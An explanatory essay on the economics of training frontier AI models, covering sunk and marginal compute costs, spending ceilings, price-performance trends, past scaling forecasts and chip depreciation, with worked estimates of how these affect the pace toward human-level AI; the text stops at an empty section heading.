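# Sunk compute costs and the pace of scaling toward human-level AI

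## What it costs to train a leading AI system, and which costs are sunk

Leading AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which means running a vast amount of data through the network on specialised chips and correcting the weights as it makes mistakes. This takes an enormous amount of computation, or "compute", which is the largest cost of the business. Companies have to order the chips, construct the buildings and secure the power long before anyone can find out how capable the finished model will be, and if the model disappoints, they will not recover most of that money.

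Training costs matter because much of AI's past progress came from spending more on training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs, but adds that recent gains have come increasingly from other techniques.

### How developers train a model

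In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly text, by predicting what comes next. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer then refines the resulting base model. An increasingly expensive part of this work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can check the answers.

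Pretraining once took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff. The balance has been shifting, since a little RL can go a long way. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored 77 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions on which its presumed base model, GPT-4o, had scored 48. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. (OpenAI has published neither figure, so this is an informed guess.)

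A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These counts usually cover only the run that produced the released model. They can leave out the compute used for a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller one imitates, or for training text written by another model. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, Epoch AI estimates that writing this text took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

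### The price of a run and the price of a training system

A training run is the process of producing one model, and its cost is the price of using the chips for that time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume a chip with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and pretraining utilisation (the fraction of peak speed a run achieves in practice) of 15 to 35 percent. At 25 percent utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $225 million.

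Outsiders rarely know the inputs to a training run well. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the number of chips, assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The three low figures multiply to $130 million and the three high ones to $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but any single published figure for a run has a wide margin of error. That includes the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that compute for a current frontier run cost approximately $500 million as of February 2026. They expect the next generation to need $1 billion to $10 billion.

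A training system is a separate purchase from a training run. It consists of the chips, buildings, network and power that developers use for their runs. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, had cost $23.4 billion by late October 2026 and was projected to cost $31.2 billion in total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The $23.4 billion is nearly fifty times the cost of the $500 million run.

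A training run costs much less than the system it uses because the system outlasts the run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Epoch AI converts the up-front cost to a yearly one by spreading it over the useful life of the equipment and adding the return that investors expect on their capital. Servers and network cost 24 percent of their purchase price each year and buildings 13 percent, and the whole site comes to about $8.5 billion a year. A run that filled the site for three months would account for roughly $2 billion of that, which is within the range Bengio and colleagues expect for the next generation. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

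The compute stock of a company, or of the world, is all the working AI chips it has, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that suppliers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s worldwide by late 2025.

### Sunk cost and marginal cost

A cost is sunk when no later decision can recover it. Marginal cost is the added cost of one more unit. Suppose a family moving house pays a nonrefundable $400 to hire a van for the weekend. By Saturday evening they have moved most of the furniture and are deciding whether to go back for an old piano. The $400 is sunk, so it shouldn't affect their decision. The marginal cost of the trip is some fuel and two hours of their time, and they should go if the piano is worth more to them than that. If the hire firm had offered $150 for an early return, only $250 would have been sunk, and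 the lost $150 would count as part of the cost of keeping the van for the piano.

A developer that has reserved chips for three years, and must pay whether or not it uses them, can start another training run for very little extra cash. The run still has an opportunity cost, which is the income the developer could have earned by using those chips to answer paying customers' questions. This is often the largest part of a run's true marginal cost.

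### Where a developer's money goes

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing capacity from cloud partners such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. The cost of chips and buildings therefore often appears in another company's accounts, while the developer's accounts show rent. Even when a purchase is sunk for Oracle, its tenant may be able to cancel the rent, depending on the contract.

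Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $4.1 billion went to research and development (R&D) compute, $2.7 billion to compute for serving users, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. R&D still accounted for most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Staff costs are easier to see at two smaller, publicly listed Chinese developers. They were about 15 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai during parts of 2025.

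Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final runs for its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. These estimates cover only three companies and measure spending rather than computation. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Even so, a company whose $500 million final run disappoints has usually sunk several times that amount into the work leading up to it.

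How much of each kind of spending the payer can get back varies a good deal:

| Spending | Resell? | Reuse? | Cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Yes, usually at a loss | Yes, for other runs, experiments or serving users | Some orders, before delivery |
| Buildings and power | Possible, but buyers are few | Yes, for later generations of chips | Phases not yet under construction |
| Research experiments | No | The findings, while they still apply | Those not yet started |
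| Final runs | Not the compute; the owner can license the model | The model, as a base or teacher for another | Midway, which frees the remaining chip time |
| Staff | No | Their know-how, while they stay | Yes, after notice and severance |
| Serving users | No | No | Yes, except for capacity under contract |

Some capacity is already being reused. SpaceX, which built very large data centres for its own AI models, now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes. Rented capacity is harder to cancel than the last column suggests. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of infrastructure agreements, 70 percent of which is non-cancellable. Anthropic has not yet paid most of that money, but the non-cancellable part is effectively sunk for any decision it makes now, apart from whatever it could earn by using the capacity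 or passing it on.

### Training compute as dollars times FLOP per dollar

One identity ties the money to the computation. Let C be training compute, S the dollars spent on it, and P the price-performance of the hardware, meaning the number of FLOP one dollar buys. Then

C = S × P

and whenever S grows by one factor and P by another, C grows by the product of the two. In the worked example above, P was about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, so $500 million would buy 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. S can be the rental price of a run or the purchase price of a training system, so long as P uses the same measure. Anyone who mixes them will be out by a factor of ten or more.

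Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that the same pace until 2030 would multiply it by roughly 3,000. If, for illustration, price-performance improved by a factor of 1.4 each year, spending would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year to sustain that pace. Over five years, hardware would contribute a factor of a little more than 5 and spending a factor of nearly 600, so the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to about $290 billion. On these assumptions, the growth of compute depends far more on willingness to spend than on better chips.

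Better methods add a third term. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method or data that reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute, E, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, A:

E = A × S × P

If a new method halves the compute that a given level of capability requires, A doubles, and the developer is as well off as if it had doubled its spending. The formula simplifies by treating efficiency as a single number. In o1, for example, a FLOP of RL added far more capability than another FLOP of pretraining would have.

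### Modest systems, human-level AI and the gap between them

Human-level AI here means AI that could do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Other writers define it differently, mostly for practical reasons. An economist interested in wages may want to include physical work, which would make the date later, since robots may well lag behind software. A company may care only about the jobs it pays for. Definitions also differ on whether to compare AI with the average adult or the best specialist in each field, and on whether success on test tasks is enough or the system must hold down a job for months. These choices matter more because AI's abilities are uneven, so systems can meet one definition years before another. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still had trouble counting the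 objects in a picture.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, prepared scenarios for 2030 with the same team that help illustrate these terms. In the most ambitious one, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, learn new skills on the job and work towards broad goals much as a remote employee would, though they still largely trail people in physical work. That is close to what "human-level AI" means here. In a slower scenario, they are useful assistants with wide knowledge and good structured reasoning, but they lack a robust ability to learn new skills. A "modest system" here means an AI of this second kind, useful but well short of human level.

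The capability gap is the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from a modest system to human-level AI. If the gap were 1,000, developers could close it by spending 10 times as much, on hardware 4 times as cost-effective, with algorithms 25 times as efficient, or by any other combination with the same product. Nobody knows the real figure, and there may not be one. If continual learning, for example, needs an idea no one has had yet, no amount of compute would be enough with existing methods.

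Past spending affects the next attempt in two ways. The money already spent is sunk, so it matters only through what it left behind, such as working chips, knowledge or debts. The level of spending already reached determines how much further S can rise before it meets the spending ceiling, which is the most that investors, companies or governments would pay for one training system given what AI has delivered so far. Both can influence whether the next step towards human-level AI comes sooner, later or not at all when developers have spent a great deal and have only a modest system to show for it.

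## Why heavy spending on modest systems leaves less room to grow

Early AI training budgets were so small that developers could multiply them again and again. That gets harder as the sums get larger, and the limited-room argument turns this into a forecast about human-level AI:

1. The compute behind the largest models has grown mainly because developers spent more, and only secondarily because chips improved.
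2. Spending on one training system has a ceiling.
3. Once spending reaches the ceiling, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves.
4. Price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, whereas compute has lately grown by a factor of three to five.

Developers who reach the spending ceiling with only a modest system will therefore close the rest of the capability gap slowly, unless better algorithms speed them up. Versions of this argument with dated predictions go back to 2018, so its past predictions can be checked against what happened.

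### Forecasts from 2018 to 2023

In 2018 OpenAI researchers reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a network that recognised images, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long anyone could afford to sustain this growth. Compute was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

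Carey used deliberately rough ceilings in this calculation. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the size of Amazon's or Google's R&D budget. For the US government, he set the ceiling at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach the private ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government ceiling in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by three or four years. After that, experiments would grow only at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the power of a chip doubles about every two years. Carey called these upper limits and warned that the trend might stop sooner.

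A ceiling delays developers only if they reach it before closing the gap. Carey thought they might well close the gap first. One yardstick was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. At a median estimate of the brain's speed, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, this came to about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. At the highest estimate, the total was far out of reach.

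Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing much faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth was harder to sustain. We should then expect to be "underwhelmed by how far along we are when the slowdown hits". An expensive but modest system therefore leaves less room to increase spending, and it also suggests that money buys less progress than people hoped.

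*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply, accepts most of this argument but identifies a gap. If capability is compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, then higher compute than expected means either that the algorithms are worse than we thought or that capability is greater. Garfinkel's conclusion follows only if we can measure capability well enough to rule out greater capability. The reply also favors a lower estimate of the brain's speed, 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. If that estimate is right, developers would soon have all the hardware they needed and would be waiting for algorithms.

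*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, priced the same trend at Google's cloud rates and compared it with large public projects. A model on the trendline would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson. In June 2026 it would have cost more than the entire US GDP. Cheaper hardware would have delayed that point only until November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or until May 2027 if it doubled every two.

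Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. Training GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had released, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, when the trendline was at nearly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They also cited chip supply and the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of processors. They advised governments to put more into talent and less into outspending rivals on compute.

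A year later Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used the argument to explain why GPT-4's success had not made them more optimistic. Their subject was AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They split AI performance into software efficiency, hardware efficiency and willingness to spend, and argued that willingness to spend had mattered as much as the other two. By their estimates, training cost rose about a million-fold, from $3 to $10 for AlexNet in 2012 to $9 million to $23 million for PaLM, a Google language model, in 2022. A second million-fold increase looked impossible to them. They put its price at around $1 trillion, which seems to be a slip, since their own figures multiply to at least $9 trillion, but it doesn't weaken their argument.

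They add to Carey by explaining why scaling gets harder before anyone runs out of money. A developer can scale a $1 model a thousandfold by renting a few more chips. Above roughly a billion dollars, scaling another tenfold requires new data centres, power plants and chip factories, and years of negotiation among companies that have no guarantee the investment will succeed. They predicted that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a model by 2030 and that spending growth would slow.

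### How spending then went

The 3.5-month doubling trend broke, but for reasons that had little to do with a spending ceiling. GPT-3 came more than two years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice the compute, although the trend implied several hundred times as much. It also cost less, probably about $4.6 million by Lohn and Musser's estimate. Nobody had come within a factor of a thousand of Carey's ceiling on private spending, so the break is weak evidence about where that ceiling lies.

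Training compute then grew quickly again, though not at the old rate. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, puts the pretraining of GPT-4 in 2022 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and that of the leading models of 2024 at possibly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The latter would be nearly a thousand times GPT-3's compute, reached in about four years. The old trendline, extended to the end of 2024, would have required 400 times as much compute as that. So Lohn and Musser were right about the trend but too early in concluding that progress would soon rest on efficiency "rather than massive increases in compute usage". They came close on GPT-4, estimating that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost about $200 million.

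On these figures, developers have also passed some of the brain milestones. Running for eighteen years at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, a low estimate for the brain, takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-4. The models of 2024 passed even 300 years' worth. Carey suggested that yardstick because AlphaGo Zero needed about 300 years of human playing time to master Go. Even with that much compute, the models were still well short of human-level AI, so either the low estimate for the brain is wrong or the algorithms are worse than the brain's.

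A current training run costs roughly $500 million, far below Carey's $20 billion ceiling for private spending. The training system at Stargate Abilene had already cost $23.4 billion by October 2026, which is above that ceiling. But Carey was thinking of a single experiment paid for from one company's research budget, and a site that also serves paying customers is easier to justify.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have been reasonably accurate so far. Their figures for AlexNet and PaLM imply that the cost of a training run rose about fourfold a year for a decade. From 2024 to 2026, the cost of a leading training system rose about 2.35-fold a year. These are different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that spending has been growing more slowly even as the sums have become enormous.

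### Nesov's calculation

The most detailed version of the argument follows the training system through time. Nesov, writing in 2025, estimated the chips, speed and full cost of each generation, and then projected the next two:

| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost of the system | Compute of a run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 | 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | – | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
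| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 10<sup>20</sup> | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $140 billion | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 2030 (if the pace held) | – | – | $770 billion | – |

The last column shows what each system could do in a run of about three and a half months at 40 percent utilisation. The 2026 row, which describes Abilene, has held up well. Epoch AI's figure for October is within Nesov's range, and its projection for the finished site is slightly above that range.

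From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the leading system grows about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. To separate money from hardware, Nesov compares the 2024 and 2026 systems. An H100 with its share of the building, network and power cost about $45,000 and delivered 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A Blackwell chip cost about $55,000 on the same basis and delivered 2.5 times as much. Price-performance therefore roughly doubled in two years, a rate of 1.42 times a year, while the cost of the whole system grew 2.35 times a year. (The two multiply to about 3.3 and not 3.55, because compute grew a little more slowly after 2024 than before.)

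If costs keep rising by a factor of 2.35 each year, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov calls "borderline plausible". The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks probably can't happen unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then. So spending levels off sometime between 2027 and 2029, after which compute grows by a factor of 1.4 each year.

Because growth compounds, this slowdown has a large effect over several years. At 3.55 times a year, compute grows about 2,000-fold in six years, which is the projected increase from the GPT-4 system of 2022 to the system of 2028. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2028, the chance that scaling alone will produce it in any given later year therefore falls sharply.

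The calculation is conditional, and its weakest assumption is the point at which spending levels off. Nesov derives every other number from hardware, but "probably can't happen" is a judgement about investors, and such judgements have a mixed record. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on training a single model. They are still right about single runs, but within five years a company was paying almost twice that for one site.

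### How fast price-performance improves

Everything after the ceiling depends on price-performance, and small differences in its rate matter a great deal over decades. The estimates vary more than one would like:

| Source | What it covers | Improvement per year | Years for a 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Hardware in general, previous 25 years | 1.8× | 13 |
| Carey | Hardware in general, years before 2018 | 1.2× | 40 |
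| Lohn and Musser | Computing since the 1940s | 1.35× | 25 |
| Lohn and Musser | The decade before 2022 | 1.15–1.26× | 33–55 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nvidia systems, about 2020 to 2023 | 1.27× | 32 |
| Nesov | Whole training systems, 2024 to 2026 | 1.42× | 22 |

Much of the disagreement is about numerical precision. Lohn and Musser found that the A100 of 2020 offered only 5 percent more computation per dollar than its 2017 predecessor when each number used 32 bits. Neural networks can work with 16 bits or fewer, and at lower precision newer chips had become two to three times faster at training. AI developers benefit from this gain, but they cannot repeat it indefinitely because there are only so many bits to remove.

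Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the A100 with the H100. A complete H100 system was 3.2 times as fast and 1.5 times as expensive, so computation per dollar grew 2.1 times in about three years. The H100 had 50 percent more transistors, a 40 percent higher clock speed, and 50 percent more operations per transistor per clock cycle. The price per transistor did not fall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected density and clock speed to improve more slowly after that. They cited forecasts from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, of density gains of 30 percent and then about 10 percent, compared with 74 to 88 percent in earlier generations.

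Nesov's figures for Blackwell, the next generation, do not support that pessimism. They show the cost of computation falling at least as fast as before, and they match Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39 times a year. That makes 1.4 a fair central guess, though applying it over twenty years is still an extrapolation. It also describes prices, which include whatever profit the chipmaker can charge.

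### Chip margins, chip output and the delay before progress slows

One reader of Nesov's post argued that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov accepted the upper end as possible. An H100 costs about $49,000 with everything around it, and if 90 percent of the server's price were margin, removing it would save about $31,000. But the saving would come only once. At growth of 1.4 times a year, it would account for 2.8 of the 22 years. If it came early, it would speed up scaling before 2030 and increase the contrast with the following decades.

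Another reader proposed counting chips instead of dollars. The compute in one training run then depends on the efficiency of each square millimetre of silicon, the area of silicon that factories produce, and the share of it used in that run. The reader guessed that for the next three years these would grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year, which multiply to about 3.3, close to Nesov's figure. After the slowdown, the reader expected the share to stop rising but factories to keep expanding, so that compute would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year. A 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years.

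The difference depends on whether a larger world supply of chips lowers their price, since that is the only way it helps a buyer with a fixed budget for a training system. Nesov doubted that it would, because each new generation of silicon is more complicated to make. The reader conceded that 1.3-fold annual growth in production might be too optimistic in the long run, particularly after 2035. Nesov's argument seems stronger as long as money is the constraint. The reader's approach is more useful for the years when factories are the constraint, which several people in the discussion expected around 2028.

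A third objection is that progress would slow only some years after compute growth does, because developers take a while to learn how to use a much larger training system and researchers go on finding better algorithms for some time on the compute they already have. The reader who raised this expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. The reader also guessed, with low confidence, that even if companies froze all compute growth and hiring at once, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. This lag would only delay the slowdown, so a few years of good progress after spending levels off would not refute the argument.

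### Money lost and the level reached

Calling a fortune "sunk" can mean that the money is lost or that spending has already reached a high level. The argument that there is limited room to grow depends mainly on the second meaning.

Suppose each training run costs ten times as much as the one before. A developer has spent $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion on four disappointing runs and is now considering a $10 billion run. The four past runs cost $1.11 billion together, or about 11 percent of the next. Recovering all of that money would let the developer make the next run 11 percent larger, a gain that better hardware provides in about four months.

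Now suppose that no investor will pay more than $10 billion for a run. The developer can still take this step, to $10 billion, but it cannot take the next one, to $100 billion. That would be true even if all its earlier runs had been free, because its spending per run would already be at the limit.

How much a developer has already spent, relative to the cost of its next training system, depends on how fast spending grows. If it buys a new system every two years and spending grows at Nesov's rate, a factor of 2.35 a year, all earlier systems together cost about 22 percent of the next. When spending levels off, the share is much larger. A developer buying its fifth system at the same price has already spent four times that price on the first four. Past losses therefore start to look large only when spending nears its ceiling, where they can matter through the debts they leave.

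### A worked example with two modest systems

Let G be the capability gap, and let R be the room left, meaning the spending ceiling divided by the cost of the present training system. Let s, p and a be the factors by which spending, price-performance and the efficiency of algorithms grow each year. The number of years to human-level AI is the larger of two quantities:

T = max [ ln G ÷ ln(s × p × a), ln(G ÷ R) ÷ ln(p × a) ]

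The quantity on the left is the time needed if spending never reaches the ceiling, and the one on the right is the time needed if it does. In the second case, spending contributes a factor of R in total, and the rest has to come from hardware and algorithms.

This example assumes a compute gap of 10,000, a spending ceiling of $100 billion, and annual growth by a factor of 2.35 in spending and 1.4 in price-performance. Algorithms stay unchanged for now, so a is 1. If the modest system needed a $100 million training system, spending can still rise a thousandfold, which takes 8.1 years. Compute meanwhile grows by a factor of 2.35 × 1.4 = 3.29 a year and closes the gap in 7.7 years, just before spending reaches the ceiling.

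If the modest system needed a $50 billion training system, spending can only double. The doubling takes less than ten months, and after that compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. Hardware has to supply a factor of 5,000 by itself, which puts human-level AI 25.3 years away. The two modest systems differ only in price. They are equally capable and need the same increase in compute to reach human level.

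Algorithmic progress shrinks the difference dramatically. If efficiency also grows 3 times a year, the cheap system is 4.0 years from human level and the expensive one 5.9. The table adds an intermediate rate and a higher ceiling:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | $100 million system | $50 billion system, $100 billion ceiling | $50 billion system, $1 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 years | 25.3 years | 18.5 years |
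| 1.5× a year | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 3× a year | 4.0 years | 5.9 years | 4.3 years |

A developer can't bring human-level AI closer by spending less. The example compares two possible worlds, one where a modest system turns out to be cheap and one where it turns out to be expensive, and nobody can choose between them. Within a single world, a developer with a $50 billion system has 500 times the compute of a developer with a $100 million system. If reaching human level takes 10,000 times the compute of the smaller system, it takes only 20 times the compute of the larger one. The bigger spender then needs 6.8 years and the smaller 7.7, even without better algorithms. As in Garfinkel's argument, the bad news is that $50 billion bought only a modest system.

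The first of the result's two assumptions is that the ceiling stays fixed. Without algorithmic progress, each tenfold rise in the ceiling shortens the wait for the expensive system by 6.8 years. But the ceiling depends on what AI has delivered, so a costly disappointment might lower it by making investors more cautious. If it fell to $25 billion, half the cost of the present system, the wait would grow from 25.3 years to 29.4.

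The other assumption is that algorithms keep improving at a steady rate after spending levels off. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the improvement may slow too. If it drops to half speed three years after the ceiling takes effect, as Nesov's reader guessed, the yearly factor would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and the expensive system would be 7.3 years from human level instead of 5.9. That is a noticeable delay but far short of 25 years, so the rate of algorithmic progress matters more to this forecast than the exact height of the ceiling.

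## What past spending leaves behind for the next attempt

A developer whose expensive system has disappointed still has chips, buildings, power connections, a trained model, data, and some idea of what went wrong. These make the next attempt cheaper, which helps offset the shrinking room for more spending. How much they help depends on how quickly each loses value, and even more on whether the next attempt is about as large as the last or many times larger.

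### How long chips last

Chips are the largest purchase, and investors disagree sharply about how long they stay useful. Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up three lifetimes. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner depreciates it, which means spreading the purchase price as an expense.

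Physically, AI chips last well. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud business shut down its last Nvidia P100s nine years after that chip's launch, and not because they had stopped working. A failure rate of 9 percent a year, which critics often quote, comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, but it counts interruptions to the job and not dead chips. At Delta, a research cluster, technicians replaced 0.36 percent of the A100s and 0.82 percent of the H100s a year. (That was only six chips in all, so the rates are rough.)

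Management chooses the accounting lives of a company's servers. Large technology companies lengthened them steadily between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own again. According to 李's Chinese article on the "depreciation time bomb", *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, by June 2026 Amazon used five years and Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet used six. The four companies' depreciation had nearly doubled in two years, to about $116 billion a year.

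Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, thinks two to three years is a realistic useful life for AI chips. He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia defends a useful life of four to six years. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) puts it at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year.

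Rental prices are evidence against the shortest of these estimates. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. Six years later, by Zeoli's figures, the chip rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029. Owners can also move ageing chips to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE expects chips to spend their third and fourth years serving users, and later years on lighter jobs such as fine-tuning.

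But rents depend on how scarce chips are. One-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and were back at $2.35 by the following March. Fortune's critic argues that demand is high only because a handful of companies use investors' money to sell computing below cost. If that is right, old chips would lose much of their value when AI disappointed everyone at once. A developer that fails while its rivals prosper can expect a much better price for its chips.

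### How much value is left after three years

Accounting rules can't determine how much a used chip contributes to the next attempt. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates four measures of a chip's value: what its owner paid, what it earns in the owner's business, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same capability would cost today. The last, replacement value, matters most for the pace of scaling because it measures how much new spending the old chips save a developer.

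Replacement value follows from price-performance. At the usual rate of 1.4 times a year, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, also report for 2006 to 2021, a dollar buys 1.4<sup>3</sup> = 2.74 times as much computation after three years, and the old chips are worth

1 ÷ 2.74 = 0.36

of their original price. Chips that cost $10 billion could be replaced for about $3.6 billion, before any allowance for wear or for the extra electricity that older chips use per operation. At 1.3 times a year the share would be 46 percent.

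Zeoli's figures for the cash an H100 earns provide a cross-check. Suppose someone bought one in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented it out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it would have earned $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third, so the owner would have recovered the purchase price within a year and a half. If it then earns $12,000 a year for three more years, 36 percent of its six-year income is still to come. The exact match is luck, because the shortage of 2023 made the first year unusually profitable.

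Buildings and power connections hold their value longer than equipment does. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) puts the accounting life of a data-centre shell at about 20 years. According to 李, equipment makes up roughly two thirds of an AI data centre's cost. If the equipment keeps 36 percent of its value after three years and everything else keeps 85 percent, the whole site keeps about 53 percent. That may be too high, since newer chips can need more power and different cooling, as Rajgopal points out, and some buildings will need a costly refit. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), contrasts AI data centres with railways, saying "we aren't building century-long infrastructure".

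### Old chips in a growing stock

A three-year-old chip still performs as many operations per second as when it was new, but the same money now buys more compute. If a developer keeps its three-year-old system and buys another at the same price, the old one adds 36 percent to the new one's compute. If the developer has instead raised its spending 2.35-fold a year, the new system costs 13 times as much as the old one and is about 36 times as fast, so the old one adds less than 3 percent.

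Leading developers' compute spending has lately grown so fast that whatever survives from a few years earlier hardly matters. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

Old chips become important once spending levels off. Suppose a company has increased its spending on chips 2.35-fold a year, while price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, and then holds its budget flat. Its compute stock still grows faster than price-performance for several years, because each purchase adds to chips that still work. The stock grows by a factor of 2.0 in the first year, then 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. After four years it is 7.9 times as large, compared with 3.8 times if it had grown only with price-performance. The difference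 is equivalent to about two years of hardware progress.

To get the full benefit in training, the company would have to combine chips of different generations, perhaps at different sites, in one run. It is easier to use the old chips to serve users and keep the new ones for training. Either way, the slowdown after spending reaches a ceiling is gradual.

### Trained models, data and knowledge

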